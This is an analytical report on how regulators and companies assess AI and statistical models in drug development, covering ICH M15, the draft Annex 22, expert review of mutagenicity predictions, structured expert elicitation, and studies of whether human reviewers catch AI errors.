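| Model impact | High: earlier trials kept everyone in hospital |
| Technical criteria | 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of those sent home have the reaction |
| Appropriateness of the approach | Earlier trials show that some participants are at low risk, and the model can identify them before dosing |
| Evaluation of the model and its results | Whether the model met the criterion on independent data |
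| Outcome of the assessment | Whether a team of experts from the relevant fields accepts the results as evidence |

To meet the technical criterion of 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 low-risk participants without a single reaction. If the true rate is 0.15%, a group of that size has only about a one in nine chance of having no reactions. So even if the rule is good enough, the company would probably need many thousands of participants to show that it meets the criterion. A looser criterion would be easier to meet, but only a different view of the harms could justify it.

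Under M15, companies should check how far their conclusions depend on the data, parameters and assumptions, but there is no numerical standard for uncertainty. One way to check is a sensitivity analysis, in which they change one or more of these and see whether the answer changes. Simulations should allow for uncertainty in the parameters and assumptions. ICH encourages validation on independent data and considers it essential in some cases. It also recommends that companies write down the criteria and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

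This suits models built from equations, whose assumptions can be listed and varied. A neural network has few assumptions to vary, so its calibration and coverage on new cases are often more informative. FDA's draft comes closer to covering these, since it asks companies to explain how they estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. However, neither document requires calibrated probabilities, so a company that wants to compare a prediction with a threshold has to check calibration itself.

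### The ten EMA–FDA principles

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten short principles that EMA and FDA agreed on in January 2026. They cover a drug's whole life from laboratory studies onwards, and most restate familiar ideas such as a clear context of use, documented data and testing in proportion to risk. They are a foundation for later standards and contain no pass marks or procedures.

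The eighth principle, the most useful for decisions, calls for testing the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. FDA's draft already recommends testing the "human-AI team" when a person makes the decision with the model's output as one input. The model's sensitivity of 90% for Drug A would therefore not be enough if doctors could overrule it. The company would also need to know how many people at risk go home after the doctors have decided.

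Under the tenth principle, users, including patients where relevant, should receive plain-language information about a model's performance and limitations. A participant in the Drug A trial might reasonably want to know how often someone sent home based on the model's prediction then has a reaction.

### Draft Annex 22 and the factory

The European rules for manufacturing are more specific. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the legally binding set of quality rules for making medicines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Commission prepared *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft addition to GMP on AI. It applies to critical uses, where a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still called it a draft in November 2026.

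A model's acceptance criteria have to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. FDA's draft sets no such minimum. To apply it, companies have to know how well the existing process works. Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of defective vials. A company that wants 95% confidence that its model does at least as well could test it on 29 defective vials, if the model catches all of them. A model that catches 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. To have an 80% chance of showing this with the same confidence, the company would need to test that model on nearly 200 defective vials. The draft that sets this minimum also calls for enough test data in every relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect, so the total could be several times larger.

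Comparing a model with human inspectors may require more than one measure. Suppose a batch of 10,000 vials contains 100 defective ones. The inspectors miss 10 of these and reject 2% of the good vials, while the model misses 5 and rejects 4% of the good vials. The model is better at finding defects but worse at sparing good vials, so it might fail if the draft is read literally. But it stops 5 more defective vials while rejecting 198 more good ones, which is worthwhile if a defective vial does more than about 40 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. The draft leaves the measures and criteria to an expert in the process, who could use this ratio to set them.

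The draft also says that models should have a confidence threshold and that manufacturers should consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. This resembles Chow's rule, but the draft does not tie the threshold to the costs of errors or require anyone to check that the confidence scores are calibrated. An undecided option can also make a model look better than the whole process. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 defective vials, catches 99% of those, and leaves the 100 hardest cases to inspectors. If the inspectors catch 70 of them, the whole process catches about 96%.

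Some companies may want to test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. They then have to define the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as they would for any other manual task. Part of the evidence that the process is reliable therefore has to come from the operator's performance instead of the model's test results. Depending on how critical the process is, someone may also have to review or test every output, in which case automating the task may save little labour.

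Evidence that a model works can go out of date. For example, a camera system may become less accurate when the lighting changes, so the draft calls for regular checks on the model's performance and the data it receives. After any change to the model or process, the company must retest the model or justify not doing so.

### The exclusion of generative AI

The draft Annex 22 permits only static and deterministic models for critical uses. A static model does not keep learning during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The draft therefore excludes generative AI, including large language models, from all critical uses. Companies may use these models for less critical work if a qualified person makes sure that the outputs are suitable.

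GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that respondents to the 2025 consultation favoured potentially allowing generative AI and large language models in manufacturing, and that EMA is reassessing their exclusion. EMA called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert opinion and evidence, with open presentations on the first day and a closed meeting of the drafting group on the second. A report was to follow.

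A lack of determinism alone is a weak reason for the exclusion. Developers can remove most of the randomness from a language model by making it always choose the most probable next word. A deterministic model can also make the same mistake every time. Variable outputs make testing harder, because one correct answer does not show that the next answer to the same question will be correct, but a company can measure how much the answers vary by repeating the question.

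A better reason for excluding language models is that they can accept almost any input and produce almost any text, while the draft's tests depend on a defined range of inputs and a known correct answer for each test case. This is a serious problem for a model that writes an investigation report, but much less so for one that can only answer "accept" or "reject" about a photograph of a vial. The context-of-use approach would assess each of these uses separately, whereas a blanket exclusion rules out both. The exclusion is easier for inspectors to enforce, though, and EMA may reasonably keep it for uses where nobody has yet shown how to test such a model.

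### When other evidence or a reviewer lowers the risk

All of these frameworks in some way let a company demand less of a model when other evidence or a person provides a check on its output. This is reasonable only if the check comes before anyone acts on the output, somebody is willing and able to change the decision because of it, and it catches the model's errors without adding too many new ones.

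The blood test for Drug A met these conditions because the test and the model made mistakes on different people. But the model already uses laboratory values, and if the blood test measures one of them, it may miss most of the people the model misses. The table compares that case with two kinds of human reviewer, using the earlier 2,000 participants. The total loss counts a needless night in hospital as 1 and a reaction at home as 500.

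| Who decides | Reactions at home | Risk among those sent home | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes home | 0 | None sent home | 1,900 |
| Model alone | 10 | 0.65% | 5,380 |
| Model and a blood test with different errors | 2 | 0.15% | 1,532 |
| Model and a blood test with mostly the same errors | 8 | 0.58% | 4,532 |
| Model and a doctor who can only keep people in | 5 | 0.36% | 3,032 |
| Model and a doctor who can overrule it either way | 14 | 0.99% | 7,494 |

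If the company counted only its sources of evidence, the two blood tests would get the same influence rating, but only the first brings the risk below the 0.2% threshold. A company that wants credit for a second source should therefore show how often that source catches the model's errors, as well as how accurate it is by itself.

Both doctors in the table notice half of the people the model wrongly cleared and needlessly keep 10% of those it rightly cleared in hospital. The second doctor also sends home one in ten of the people the model flagged, but cannot tell which of them are safe. Nine of the people this doctor sends home have the reaction, so adding this doctor makes the outcome worse than using the model alone. A reviewer who can only add precautions cannot increase the number of reactions at home, but can still keep people in hospital needlessly. A reviewer who can also remove precautions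 has to be good at recognising the model's false alarms.

The doctor's actual influence may also differ from the influence stated on paper. EMA's text of M15 defines model influence as the "intended weight" of the model's results. If a busy doctor approves whatever the model recommends, the model's output alone still determines the decision, and its influence is high whatever the company wrote in the table. The eighth EMA–FDA principle matters because testing is needed to find out how often reviewers do this.

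The sample in FDA's Drug B example protects against widespread faults much better than scattered ones. Suppose the laboratory measures 20 vials from each batch. If a fault has left 30% of the vials underfilled and the camera system has missed it, the sample will almost certainly include at least one underfilled vial. The chance falls to 18% if only 1% of the vials are underfilled, and to 2% if 0.1% are. The sample therefore reduces the need to worry about a fault that affects much of a batch. For scattered faults, the camera system is nearly the only safeguard, so the manufacturer should test its ability to find them as if there were no sample.

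## What expert review adds to a prediction

A reviewer improves a decision only if they know something relevant that the model's output does not already reflect. In the Drug A example, the doctor who could overrule the model either way had no such knowledge, and so made the trial more dangerous.

Expert review is a documented assessment by a qualified person that accepts, resolves or overturns a model's prediction. A reviewer can bring evidence the model did not use, such as an Ames result for a related molecule from the company's own files. She can check whether the molecule is inside the model's applicability domain, where there is reason to rely on it. She can also give a mechanistic reason to doubt the prediction, such as a bulky group next to the suspicious fragment that keeps it from reacting with DNA. A toxicologist who only notes that a score of 0.62 is above the 0.5 cut-off and signs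 the form has done none of these, and knows no more than before about whether the impurity is a mutagen.

Overturning a prediction can take strong evidence. In the data from Amberg and colleagues, 37.5% of the chemicals that a rule-based model flagged and a statistical model cleared were mutagens, or odds of 0.6 to 1. To bring the probability that such an impurity is a mutagen below the 5% threshold from the earlier example, the reviewer needs evidence more than 11 times as likely for a harmless impurity as for a mutagen. The result for one tested relative may not be that strong. If the relative was also in the statistical model's training set, its result already contributed to the prediction, and counting it again as independent evidence would exaggerate the case for clearing the impurity.

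### How M7 combines two kinds of model

EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* calls for two complementary models, one rule-based and one statistical. Ideally the two fail in different ways. A rule-based model has no rule for a hazard that nobody has recognised. A statistical model can pick up patterns that no expert has noticed, but it can also link mutagenicity to a fragment that merely tends to occur alongside the real cause.

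The company then assigns the impurity to one of five classes. Classes 1 and 2 are for known mutagens. Class 3 is for impurities with an alert but no test data, which the company must control or test. Class 4 is for impurities that share their alert with a compound that tested negative, either the drug or a related compound. Class 5 is for impurities with no alerts, or with enough data to dismiss them. Companies can treat classes 4 and 5 as ordinary impurities. An alert from either model puts the impurity in class 3 by default, unless a reviewer can refute it.

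The table gives the share of mutagens that Amberg and colleagues found for each main combination of results. "Indeterminate" means the model covered the chemical but the evidence was too mixed for an answer.

| Rule-based model | Statistical model | Chemicals | Mutagens | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | Control or test |
| Positive | Indeterminate | 516 | 50.6% | Control or test, unless review refutes the alert |
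| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% | Control or test, unless review refutes the alert |
| Positive | Out of domain | 296 | 36.2% | Control or test, unless review refutes the alert |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% | Control or test, unless review refutes the alert |
| Negative | Indeterminate | 668 | 23.2% | Review |
| Negative | Out of domain | 2,027 | 11.8% | Review |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% | Review |
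| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | Accept after a quick check |

When the rule-based model raises an alert, it makes almost no difference whether the statistical model predicts a negative or the chemical is outside its domain. A reviewer should therefore check that the statistical model's training set contained the fragment that triggered the alert before treating a negative prediction as refuting it.

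The chemicals that both models cleared include about 646 mutagens, compared with about 274 in the two groups where one model gave a positive and the other a negative. Reviewers naturally concentrate on those conflicts. Amberg and colleagues consider a rapid visual check enough for chemicals that both models cleared, which seems reasonable because a thorough review would have to go through about 12 of them for each mutagen. They also point out that an error rate of 8% is similar to the rate at which repeated Ames tests disagree, so the test may have misclassified some of the 646.

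The percentages may not apply exactly to a new drug's impurities, because the data came from several companies with different base rates, and companies have generally tested only impurities that already had an alert.

### When the molecule is out of domain

Out-of-domain results are common. Amberg and colleagues cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, in which 18% of the impurities had one. Companies used expert knowledge to settle 70% of these cases, tested or controlled the impurity in 21%, ran another model in 6% and did nothing further in 3%.

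When one model does not cover a molecule, EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers on assessment and control* (2023) does not let a company assign the molecule to class 5 based on the other model alone. The company must provide further evidence, such as Ames results for similar molecules, an expert's assessment of whether the structure could react with DNA, or a prediction from another validated model of the same type that does cover the molecule.

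ICH reasons that a mutagen is unlikely to be out of domain because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. The data only partly support this. Among chemicals that the rule-based model cleared, 11.8% were mutagens when the molecule was outside the statistical model's domain, compared with 8.1% when the statistical model gave a negative. The statistical model's score can still help separate lower-risk from higher-risk molecules when they are out of domain. Mutagens made up 8.8% of those with scores below 0.2 and 17.1% of those with scores between 0.2 and 0.4. The latter figure is no better than the base rate.

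The *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) from Lhasa Limited, which makes Derek Nexus, suggest more caution. A negative prediction paired with an out-of-domain or equivocal one counts as uncertain and could conservatively be treated as positive. To conclude that the result is negative, the reviewer needs strong evidence that the unfamiliar fragment occurs in the same surroundings in chemicals that tested negative.

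When a compound is outside a model's domain, reviewers can sometimes use their knowledge of chemistry to assess a related compound with known results instead. Amberg and colleagues describe one such impurity that breaks down rapidly in water to aniline, which is negative in the Ames test, so the reviewers put the impurity in class 5. In another case, competent reviewers could agree on the facts and still choose different classes. That out-of-domain impurity reacts with water to form hydrazoic acid, which shows evidence of mutagenicity, so the cautious choice was class 3. But a company could also argue for class 5, because sodium azide, a closely related salt, had not caused cancer in a two-year animal study.

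### What a reviewer has to document

M7 requires little more than a rationale for the final conclusion. Amberg, Barber and colleagues, in *Establishing best practise in the application of expert review of mutagenicity*, observed that expert analysis had largely been left undefined. According to *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, a lack of consensus on how to make expert judgements led to a workshop in Tokyo in 2016.

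Later guidance from regulators is more concrete. EMA's questions and answers recommend a table with the impurity's structure, each model's result, any Ames result, the final class and the supporting evidence, including the expert's analysis. The company can also record the software's name and version. A company that looks at the structure and sees no alert still needs QSAR predictions to put the impurity in class 5. FDA reviewers may ask the agency's computational toxicologists for their own assessment if, for example, the company's conclusion conflicts with its models' predictions and the company doesn't explain why.

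Those specialists apply expert knowledge to every QSAR analysis they run, according to *Improving (Q)SAR Review with Structure-Data Files (SD Files)* (Kruhlak, 2022). They examine the training chemicals behind an alert and search a database of about 35,000 structures for others that the model did not use. They must also check that they are assessing the right molecule. When a company submits only a picture of the structure, FDA staff have to redraw it, and a small error such as an extra carbon atom or a group in the wrong position can change the prediction.

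A comparison with a tested molecule is easy to get wrong. FDA's *Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge* (2024) examined 109 of these consultations, of which 14 involved a class 4 argument. Common faults were a comparison molecule that was too different, one that had tested positive, and one with poor data or none. To use the argument properly, the reviewer has to show that:

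- the comparison molecule was negative in a full, regulatory-grade Ames test;
- both molecules have the same alert in the same chemical surroundings;
- the comparison molecule has no feature that switches the alert off and is missing from the impurity;
- the impurity has no feature that could make the alert more active, and no other alert that still needs an explanation.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug and its impurity both contained an aromatic amine, and the drug had tested negative for mutagenicity. But a bulky group surrounded the amine in the drug and may have stopped the body from converting it into a mutagen. The impurity had no such group, so the drug's negative result did not justify clearing the impurity.

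### One compound, step by step

For a workshop in 2019, toxicologists reviewed 20 compounds that the organisers expected to give ambiguous predictions. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes reviews that used Lhasa's rule-based model, Derek Nexus, and its statistical model, Sarah Nexus. Compound 1 was an aromatic amide with a bromine atom. Derek Nexus gave a positive prediction, while Sarah Nexus gave a negative one with 40% confidence, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%. By default, the compound would go into class 3.

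1. The reviewers read the explanation for the alert. Aromatic amides can become mutagenic because the body converts them to amines and then to a highly reactive ion that damages DNA. The amine was therefore the molecule to assess.
2. They looked for reasons why this might not happen. According to the notes in Derek Nexus, related amines are not mutagenic if they carry groups that pull electrons away strongly or moderately. The bromine might have this effect, although the compound narrowly missed the software's definition of the exception.
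3. They ran Sarah Nexus on the amine, which gave another negative prediction, with a confidence of 31%.
4. They looked for tested relatives of the amine. 4-bromoaniline has the bromine in the same position, and 3-aminobenzoic acid has the same acid group. Both were negative in several strains.
5. They overturned the positive prediction and put the compound in class 5. Its actual Ames result was negative.

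The argument was good but not conclusive. Each relative shared only one of the amine's two features, so the reviewers had to assume that the combination was harmless too. Both relatives were also in Sarah's training set, so the Ames results were not new evidence. The reviewers contributed by using the mechanism to work out which results mattered.

For compound 11, the reviewers overturned a negative prediction instead. Derek Nexus had an alert for a group in the compound that can release formaldehyde. Sarah Nexus predicted a negative result with 58% confidence, higher than for compound 1, but its training set contained no chemicals with that group. The Ames result was positive. Compound 19 contained a group that neither model covered. The reviewers put the compound in class 3 because chemists use it as a reagent that reacts readily with other molecules, and its Ames result was also positive.

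For three other compounds, all acid halides, the difficulty was the Ames test itself. These chemicals react with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent for the test, to form mutagens, so the result can depend on which solvent the laboratory chose. Foster and colleagues left all three unclassified and suggested that companies could instead show that the manufacturing process removes such reactive chemicals.

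### Changing a prediction and being right

Jayasekara and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the impact of expert knowledge on ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, analysed FDA's reviews of 1,002 impurities. Reviewers overturned 26% of the default predictions and resolved 91% of the equivocal ones. Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential* reports rates of 24% for downgrading positive predictions and 4.6% for upgrading negative ones. The most common reasons were that the alert had different chemical surroundings in the training chemicals, or that those chemicals contained other alerts that could explain their positive test results.

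In an earlier FDA analysis of 519 impurities, reported by Amberg and colleagues, reviewers changed far fewer clear predictions, switching 4.2% of the positives to negative and 2.1% of the negatives to positive. The gap between 4.2% and 24% may come partly from different ways of combining the models into a starting prediction or counting downgrades.

These figures show how often reviewers disagreed with the software, not how often they were right. In the data from Amberg and colleagues, 2,105 chemicals had clear answers from both models and at least one positive prediction, and about 49% of them were mutagens. If two reviewers each downgraded 24% of these chemicals, or about 505, they would have the same overturn rate. But a perfect reviewer would clear only non-mutagens, while one who chose at random would clear about 245 mutagens.

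The same problem affects claims about indeterminate results. In the earlier FDA analysis, reviewers changed 61% of these to negative and 11% to positive. Amberg and colleagues take this as support for the view that most indeterminate results are not meaningful signals and that reviewers can readily downgrade them. The Ames results are better evidence than these changes, which are the reviewers' own opinions. When one model was indeterminate and the other was indeterminate or negative, most of the chemicals were not mutagens, but a reviewer who cleared them all would have been wrong about roughly 20% of them.

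Measuring accuracy requires test results. The study of 1,002 impurities included a check against 36 compounds with known Ames results, too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers were right about 32 of the 36, for example, their true accuracy could plausibly be between 75% and 96%. The workshop exercise is even smaller, but Foster and colleagues give the full results for the 17 compounds left after excluding the acid halides.

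| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus alone | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Sarah Nexus alone | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Both, with any positive counting as positive | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| After expert review | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Expert review produced more than twice as many correct answers as the combined prediction, and three more than Derek Nexus alone. Two of the five remaining errors were mutagens that the reviewers had cleared. Foster and colleagues work for the company that sells the software, and they caution that the sample is small and the organisers chose unusually hard compounds. Even so, the exercise is better evidence that review helps than any overturn rate.

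Larger surveys can combine the effect of expert review with that of a second model. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* reports that rule-based models had negative predictive values of at least 78% at every participating company, and that further steps, including expert review, often raised this above 90%. In the data from Amberg and colleagues, the negative predictive value was about 92% when two models both predicted a negative, without any review. The two sets of chemicals differ, but a value above 90% does not by itself show that expert review improved the predictions.

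Software can do part of a reviewer's work. *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review* describes a semi-automated tool in Lhasa's software and finds that a fairly small number of standard arguments can accurately resolve many cases. If the software already checks whether another alert explains the training chemicals' results, a reviewer adds little by repeating the check, but can still contribute unpublished test results or knowledge of chemistry that nobody has turned into a rule.

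### The A-Lab's new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The team chose targets that calculations predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged.

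In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues, a group of solid-state chemists and crystallographers, re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The calculations had assumed that each element has its own positions, so they predicted ordered versions that looked new. The group also judged the automated analysis of the diffraction patterns unreliable.

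Leeman and colleagues made no new samples, but they reanalyzed the A-Lab's published data and compared the products with known materials. They also had a physical reason to doubt the prediction, since elements with similar atoms often mix at high temperatures. A better fit between the pattern and the predicted structure would have answered this objection only if it also ruled out the disordered version, in which those elements are mixed.

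Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction data better, but maintained that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. So the two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A laboratory that chooses recipes and makes powders without human help is an achievement even if none of the powders is new, but the paper's title described the materials as novel.

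### Research by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues applied expert review to whole research projects. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

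The original authors were unusually well qualified as reviewers because they had already worked on the same questions and could judge whether an experiment answered them. That earlier work also gave them a stake in their own approach, which might make them harsher on a different one. Two rejections show that working code does not guarantee acceptable research, but they do not show how often such agents fail. The test would be fairer if reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had done the work.

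### When the expert has to supply the probability

An M7 review assigns a class, but some decisions need a probability that no model can supply. For example, the assurance calculation for a clinical trial needs a prior distribution for the drug's true effect. If a company asks its experts for one, the most senior or confident person may determine the answer. Formal elicitation is a structured way of turning expert knowledge into probabilities.

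The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, aims for an agreed distribution. The usual steps are:

1. A facilitator defines the quantity precisely, gives the experts a summary of the evidence and trains them in judging probabilities.
2. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, then a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.
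3. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all to the group.
4. The experts explain their differences, especially where one of them knows of evidence that the others had missed.
5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a final distribution, checks its implications with the group and records the reasons.

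For the blood-pressure drug in the earlier example, a group might agree on a median effect of 10 points, with quartiles of about 6.6 and 13.4, which match the earlier bell curve. If discussion lowered the median to 7 points without changing the spread, the assurance would fall from 75% to 56%, and the company might not run the trial.

SHELF draws on psychological findings that people stay too close to the first number they hear and give ranges that are too narrow. *Better decision making in drug development through adoption of formal prior elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2018) describes its use at the drug company GSK. GSK's experience shows that a company can use the method routinely, but not that the resulting probabilities are accurate. SHELF does not score the experts against known answers, and a group can agree on a probability that rests on a shared mistaken assumption.

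Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, scores the experts. Besides the real question, each expert answers at least ten or so seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get more weight if the true answers to the seed questions fall within their ranges about 90% of the time and above their medians about half the time, and then if their ranges are narrow. The first measure is called statistical accuracy, and experts who score below a cut-off on it get no weight. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions for the real question.

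If only four of an expert's ten ranges contained the truth, that expert would get little or no weight, however narrow the ranges were, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. The weights can change the decision. Suppose one expert expects 2% of a group of impurities to be mutagens and another expects 14%. With equal weights, the average is 8%, which is above the 5% threshold. If the first expert gets 90% of the weight based on their answers to the seed questions, the average is 3.2%, and the company would accept the impurities.

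Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 earlier studies. They calculated the experts' weights from some of the seed questions and scored the weighted judgments on the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. Robert Clemen (2008) had earlier tested a smaller group of studies and found no clear advantage. Cooke developed the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but scoring on separate questions is the right kind of test. The test still measures performance on seed questions, and that performance is relevant to the real question only if both require similar knowledge.

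An Ames test for a single impurity costs a little over $10,000, which may be less than a workshop of experts, so formal elicitation makes more sense for questions that no quick test can answer. Cooke's seed questions could still be useful in toxicology. A company with unpublished Ames results could hide them from its reviewers, ask for a probability for each chemical, and find out which reviewers improve on the models' predictions.

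## Whether human reviewers catch model errors

The usual argument for having a person check a model is that people and models make different mistakes. Suppose a model misses 20% of hazards, and a reviewer working alone also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses a fifth of the hazards the model missed, so 4% of all hazards get past both.

This works only if the reviewer examines every case as carefully as she would without the model's answer. The model alone misses 20% of hazards. If she accepts 80% of its negative predictions without examining them, 16% of all hazards get through. She examines the other 4% that the model missed and overlooks a fifth of them, which adds 0.8%. In total, 16.8% of hazards get through, which is not much better than the model alone.

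The model and the reviewer can also miss the same hazards when the reviewer examines everything, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half the hazards are easy and half are hard, and the model and the reviewer each miss 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Each misses 20% overall, but about 7% of hazards get past both, compared with 4% if all hazards were equally hard.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

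Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to limited attention. People skip the check most often when they have a lot else to think about, so a reviewer is less likely to catch a model's errors when busy.

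The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it forecast better than they did. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that some doctors may distrust a polyp detector after seeing it raise too many false alarms, while others may defer to it when their own judgement is better.

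### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

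The effect of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still worse than the AI alone.

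Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI gets it wrong. This is a guess, but it fits both examples. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

These experiments predate the current language models, but later trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either the students or the model alone.

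### A direct test of independence

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough figures in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to test the independence argument. They asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could then change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025.

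The physicians were right 70.8% of the time before seeing CORA's answers and 82.6% of the time after. The study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been right more often if they had copied all of its answers.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The table shows how often the physicians were wrong in those same 92.

| | Physicians also wrong | Share of CORA's errors |
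|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 27 | 29% |
| Before they saw CORA's answer | 44 | 48% |
| After they saw it | 61 | 66% |

The figure rose from 29% to 48% because questions that were hard for CORA also tended to be hard for the physicians. It rose further to 66% because the physicians gave up 17 correct answers after seeing a wrong one. They avoided only about a third of CORA's errors, but would have been expected to avoid 71% if their errors had been independent of CORA's.

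The physicians also rejected good advice too often. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, but in 61 of these the physician did not adopt CORA's answer. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did. A company that worried only about automation bias and urged its reviewers to be more sceptical could lower their overall accuracy.

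Citations made the physicians more willing to follow both good and bad advice. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 if they did not. Some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because they already found CORA's answer convincing, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. The study also had no group that got a second try without CORA, so some of the overall improvement might have come from the second try alone.

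### Trials with planted errors

CORA's errors arose naturally, but other researchers plant errors in a model's advice to measure their effect in a randomised trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors.

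Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

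Seeing the model's reasoning may not help reviewers catch its errors either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a misleading response from a language model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

Some specialists resist model errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read slides with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists did worse by adopting its error in only 12 of them. Those 12 exclude any slides the pathologist would have misread without AI. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant false statements, and the cardiologists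 overseeing it caught most of them. In both studies, experts were checking work in their own specialty and had the evidence in front of them.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from routine practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

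*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, because detecting more cancers does not prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

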